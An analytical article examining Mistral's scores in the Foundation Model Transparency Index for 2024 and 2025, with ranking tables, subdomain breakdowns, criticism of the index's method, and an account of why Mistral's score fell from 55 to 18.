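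Mistral disclosed even less about risks than in 2024. It had published 14 test results on Mistral Medium 3's capabilities, but Stanford CRFM found no risk evaluations, no outside safety testing before release and no results for safeguards added in training. Mistral scored zero on all nine indicators in these areas. As part of its child safety commitments, it had promised to stress-test its models for their ability to produce abuse material, but the researchers found no results from such tests.

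Mistral scored better on safeguards that customers can add. Its API has a "safe mode" that inserts a system prompt much like the safety prompt of 2023. Mistral also offers a moderation service that flags nine categories of content, using a classifier built on its Ministral 8B model. As with Mistral 7B, it is largely up to customers to switch these safeguards on.

Mistral's disclosure about enforcement improved. Its terms of service now describe automated monitoring for abuse, which covers the API unless a customer has arranged for Mistral to retain no data. This disclosure earned a point, but Stanford CRFM found no figures on how many violations Mistral had detected or what it had done about them.

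Three of Mistral's 18 points in 2025 came from one clause in those terms, which forbids "vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. The researchers took the ban to mean that Mistral has no reward scheme for people who find flaws, no process for reporting them and no legal protection for those who test in good faith, and they gave it a point for each. In 2024, by contrast, Mistral had earned a point because outsiders were free to test its model.

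Stanford CRFM also gave Mistral a point for two commitments to governments. One is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Their developers must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, but they have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A company can therefore comply without the public seeing its framework.

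The other commitment was made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where Mistral and other companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, including thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable. In December 2025, the researchers found no information on Mistral's risk thresholds.

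## How did Mistral compare with other developers, and what does a score of 55 mean?

Mistral came ninth of the 14 developers in the May 2024 index. Its 55 points were slightly below the mean of 57.93 and the median of 57. It came fifth among the six developers that had released their model's weights, ahead only of Adept, an American start-up.

| Rank | Developer | Model | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
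| 1 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow | StarCoder | open | 85 |
| 2= | AI21 Labs | Jurassic-2 | closed | 75 |
| 2= | Aleph Alpha | Luminous Supreme | closed | 75 |
| 4 | IBM | Granite | closed | 64 |
| 5 | Microsoft | Phi-2 | open | 62 |
| 6 | Meta | Llama 2 | open | 60 |
| 7 | Stability AI | Stable Video Diffusion | open | 58 |
| 8 | Writer | Palmyra-X | closed | 56 |
| 9 | Mistral | Mistral 7B | open | 55 |
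| 10 | Anthropic | Claude 3 | closed | 51 |
| 11 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | closed | 49 |
| 12 | Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | closed | 47 |
| 13 | Amazon | Titan Text Express | closed | 41 |
| 14 | Adept | Fuyu-8B | open | 33 |

Scores in the middle of the ranking are close together, with Mistral one point below Writer and five below Meta. The two researchers who scored the reports initially disagreed on about 15 indicators per company, so gaps this small don't mean much.

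Mistral trailed the top developers by enough to matter. StarCoder's developers finished 30 points ahead of Mistral, and 17 of those points came from the upstream domain, where they earned all 32. Aleph Alpha, the other EU company, finished 20 points ahead without making its weights public. It scored on at least six of the ten data indicators, while Mistral scored on two, so European law is not a good explanation for how little Mistral disclosed about its training data. Aleph Alpha cited German copyright law only as its reason for not giving outsiders the data itself, which it said it had to delete after use.

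Developers that released their models' weights scored somewhat higher, with a median of 59 compared with 53.5 for closed developers. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the difference to the upstream indicators, but they add that releasing weights does not necessarily make a company more open about data, compute or use. Mistral is a good example of a company that released weights without being more open in those areas.

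### Where Mistral gained and lost points

The table compares Mistral with the average of all 14 developers in ten of the larger subdomains, starting with those where Mistral was furthest ahead.

| Subdomain | Mistral | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Data labour | 100% | 50% |
| Model mitigations | 60% | 31% |
| Methods | 100% | 79% |
| Model basics | 100% | 89% |
| Capabilities | 100% | 89% |
| Impact | 14% | 15% |
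| Data | 20% | 34% |
| Risks | 14% | at least 30% |
| Usage policy | 40% | 57% |
| Compute | 14% | 51% |

The average for risks is a lower bound, calculated from the number of developers that described risks (12), demonstrated them (8), and tested for unintentional harm (5) and intentional harm (4).

Mistral's total was below average because it scored poorly on data, compute, risks and impact. It earned 5 of the 31 points available on these four subjects (16%), when the average was at least 32%. On the other 69 indicators it was about as open as its competitors, earning 50 points (72%) when the average was at most 69%. The four weak subjects include the ones an outsider would most need to know about to judge how Mistral built the model and what harm it might do.

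Mistral lagged behind other developers most clearly on compute. The average compute score rose from 17% in October 2023 to 51% in May 2024, and six companies disclosed new information about how much computation they had used. Mistral also scored poorly on impact, but so did almost every other developer.

### How much depends on a few answers

Mistral's total depends heavily on its statement that it used no outside data workers. Without the seven labour indicators, it would have 48 out of 93 points, or 52%, against an average of about 59%. The effect is greater in the upstream domain, where removing those indicators lowers Mistral's score from 47% to 32% but the average only from 46% to about 45%.

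Without the labour points, Mistral would probably also have dropped a place. Anthropic finished four points behind Mistral, so it would have moved ahead unless it had earned at least three labour points. Microsoft, Stability AI and StarCoder's developers also had full marks on labour, and Aleph Alpha had five points, but the other nine developers, including Anthropic, averaged fewer than two.

The points that look like mistakes or generous readings affect the total less. If the researchers had withheld the points for wages, third-party partners and the feedback summary, Mistral would have scored 52 and still ranked ninth.

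Mistral gained more from new disclosures than the average developer did. Its report marks about 19 answers as new, and all but one of those scored, so about 18 of its 55 points came from new disclosures and about 37 from information that was already public. The average developer disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators and gained 14.2 points from it, which leaves about 44 points for older information. Mistral was therefore about seven points below the average before the index process began, and it finished three below. Its seven labour points are probably among the new ones, since companies disclosed more new information about labour than about any other subject.

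### Criticisms of the index

The best-known criticism of the index is *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023), published on the blog of EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. It addresses the first edition and predates Mistral's report, but most of its argument also applies to Mistral's score because the index's researchers kept the same 100 indicators in 2024.

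Their main complaint is that the index measures how well a company has documented a commercial product. They write that machine learning researchers usually call a project more transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures. They calculate that a developer that concentrated on these could score as low as 30. GPT-4 scored 48 in 2023 and got half the points for methods and model basics, although in their view OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it made the model.

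By the researchers' standard that EleutherAI describes, Mistral 7B does well on the model itself, which anyone can download, and on evaluation, where Mistral earned the point for tests that outsiders can repeat. It fails on data. That seems to merit a more definite verdict than 55 out of 100, since a company that had disclosed half of everything could get about the same score.

EleutherAI also objected to the index's weighting. It counted only three points for the two matters it considered most fundamental, one for releasing the weights and two for giving access to the data. The index's researchers replied that releasing weights helps a developer score on six indicators, including those for version numbers and a change log. The critics pointed out that GPT-4 had earned five of the six with its weights kept secret. The critics have the stronger argument here, because Mistral finished only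 six points ahead of OpenAI even though it let anyone download and study its model and OpenAI did not.

Other weightings would not necessarily change Mistral's position, however. If the three domains counted equally, Mistral would score 54.8% and the average would be about 57.3%, almost the same as before. Mistral's position would change substantially only if particular subjects, such as model weights or training data, counted for much more, and people would disagree about which subjects to choose.

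EleutherAI also objected that many of the questions make sense only for a company that runs a model as a service. Its example was BLOOMZ, an open research model from the BigScience project. The critics found more than ten indicators that could not sensibly apply to BLOOMZ, and said the index's researchers had overlooked information in its published papers, such as who owned the computers. They gave BLOOMZ a score of 85, compared with 53 in the index. They acknowledged that they had a stake in the result, because they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had.

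This objection is weaker for Mistral, which sold access to Mistral 7B, so it was reasonable to ask about its terms of service and user data. The complaint about overlooked papers is also weaker in 2024, when companies supplied the information themselves. But the critics were right that a developer can't count the users of a downloaded model, and this still affected Mistral's score for impact.

EleutherAI argued that describing possible harms doesn't make a developer more transparent, any more than handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries does for a gun company. This is a fair criticism of the indicators based on descriptions of risks, but it is weaker against those based on test results, since a measured rate of toxic answers is a fact about the model. Mistral's low score on risks would therefore remain a problem even if the researchers dropped the description indicators.

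A research collaboration came first in the 2024 ranking and two start-ups tied for second, while Google and Amazon finished near the bottom. The critics had predicted that the index would become a "pay-to-win game" in which large companies hired people to write documentation, and the ranking doesn't support the part about large companies. Effort does seem to matter, though, since AI21 Labs went from 25 points to 75 in about seven months with the same model. Some of that increase came from disclosing real information, including the carbon emissions from training, so it is also evidence that the index can get companies to disclose more.

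The index's researchers acknowledge several of these problems. The journal version of *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) repeats the first edition's warning that companies can treat transparency as a game or use it to deflect scrutiny. It cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. EleutherAI had already complained that the first edition listed such dangers and then failed to avoid any of them.

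Bommasani and colleagues describe some limitations that are relevant to Mistral. They count only public information, although some developers told them they share much more with their customers. They also use the same indicators for companies that sell mainly to businesses and those that sell to the public. A company can also score zero on an indicator without hiding anything, since some developers said they lacked the information or that a supplier had it. This might explain why Mistral, which trained on CoreWeave's hardware, gave no figure for energy, but not why it left out the number of training tokens, which it must have known.

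### The fall to 18

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results of the latest edition of the index on 9 December 2025. Mistral scored 18, down 37 points from 2024, the largest fall of any company scored in both years. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan and colleagues put it in the bottom group with the image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI, which scored 14 each. Among the nine companies in both editions, Mistral fell from fifth in 2024 to last in 2025.

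| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | researchers |

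At least four things changed between Mistral's two scores: the indicators, the type of model, Mistral's participation and the amount it disclosed. These changes overlap, so nobody can divide the 37-point difference exactly among them, but their effects can be roughly estimated.

The researchers replaced many of the 2024 indicators and made others stricter. In 2024, for example, a developer could earn a separate point for disclosing each of its model's input, output, components, size and architecture, but in 2025 it had to disclose all five to earn one point. Mistral had said that Mistral Medium 3 takes text and images and produces text, but earned no point for this. It also earned no point for its feedback channel, because it published no summary of the feedback. Its system of version names earned no point because Mistral did not explain how it tells users that it is retiring a model. Under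 the old indicators, these disclosures would probably have earned four points. The researchers also replaced the seven labour indicators, on which Mistral had full marks, with three.

Under the new indicators, the other eight companies scored in both editions lost only about two points on average, although IBM's large gain pulled that average up. Their median change was a loss of five or six points. The average for the whole index fell by 17 points, but much of that drop came from a change in which companies were scored. The five that left, including StarCoder's developers, had averaged 63 in 2024, and the four newcomers averaged 22. Across the nine companies in both editions, the average fell by six.

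Mistral had not released the weights of Mistral Medium 3, so it lost the point for open weights and probably those for basic properties and detailed architecture. With all three points it would have scored 21, still well below the next company, Alibaba, which scored 26. Open weights did not guarantee a good score, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released theirs and finished in the bottom half.

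Mistral submitted no report. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit one, down from 74% in 2024. The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. Companies that care about transparency are presumably more likely to take part, so participation can't account for the whole difference. Anthropic didn't submit a report either, and it lost only five points.

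Still, Mistral could have raised its score considerably just by replying. By a count of the report that Stanford CRFM compiled, Mistral scored zero on 19 indicators outside data and compute where a developer can earn the point by stating that it has no such practice or information. They include whistleblower policies, outside safety testing before release and a body that reviews models before deployment. Mistral could have earned the point with one sentence wherever such a statement was true. Not all of them would have been, since Mistral does enforce its usage policy, for example.

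The researchers were not especially hard on Mistral in its absence. They gave it a point for a public roadmap because it had hinted in a launch post that it was working on "something 'large'", and another for disclosing a way to detect machine-generated content, based on a watermarking clause in its terms. That clause seems to concern tracing copies of models that Mistral supplies to certain customers, not recognising text that a model has written.

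Part of the fall in Mistral's score reflects a real loss of information. In 2025 Mistral earned none of the 34 upstream points, even for things it had disclosed in 2024, such as its training stages and who owned its hardware. The researchers also found no figure for the size of the model assessed in 2025, even with an AI agent helping them search. Mistral had given the size of Mistral 7B when it first announced that model. It might have recovered some of these points by participating more fully, but probably few of those for training data, which it had a policy of not discussing.
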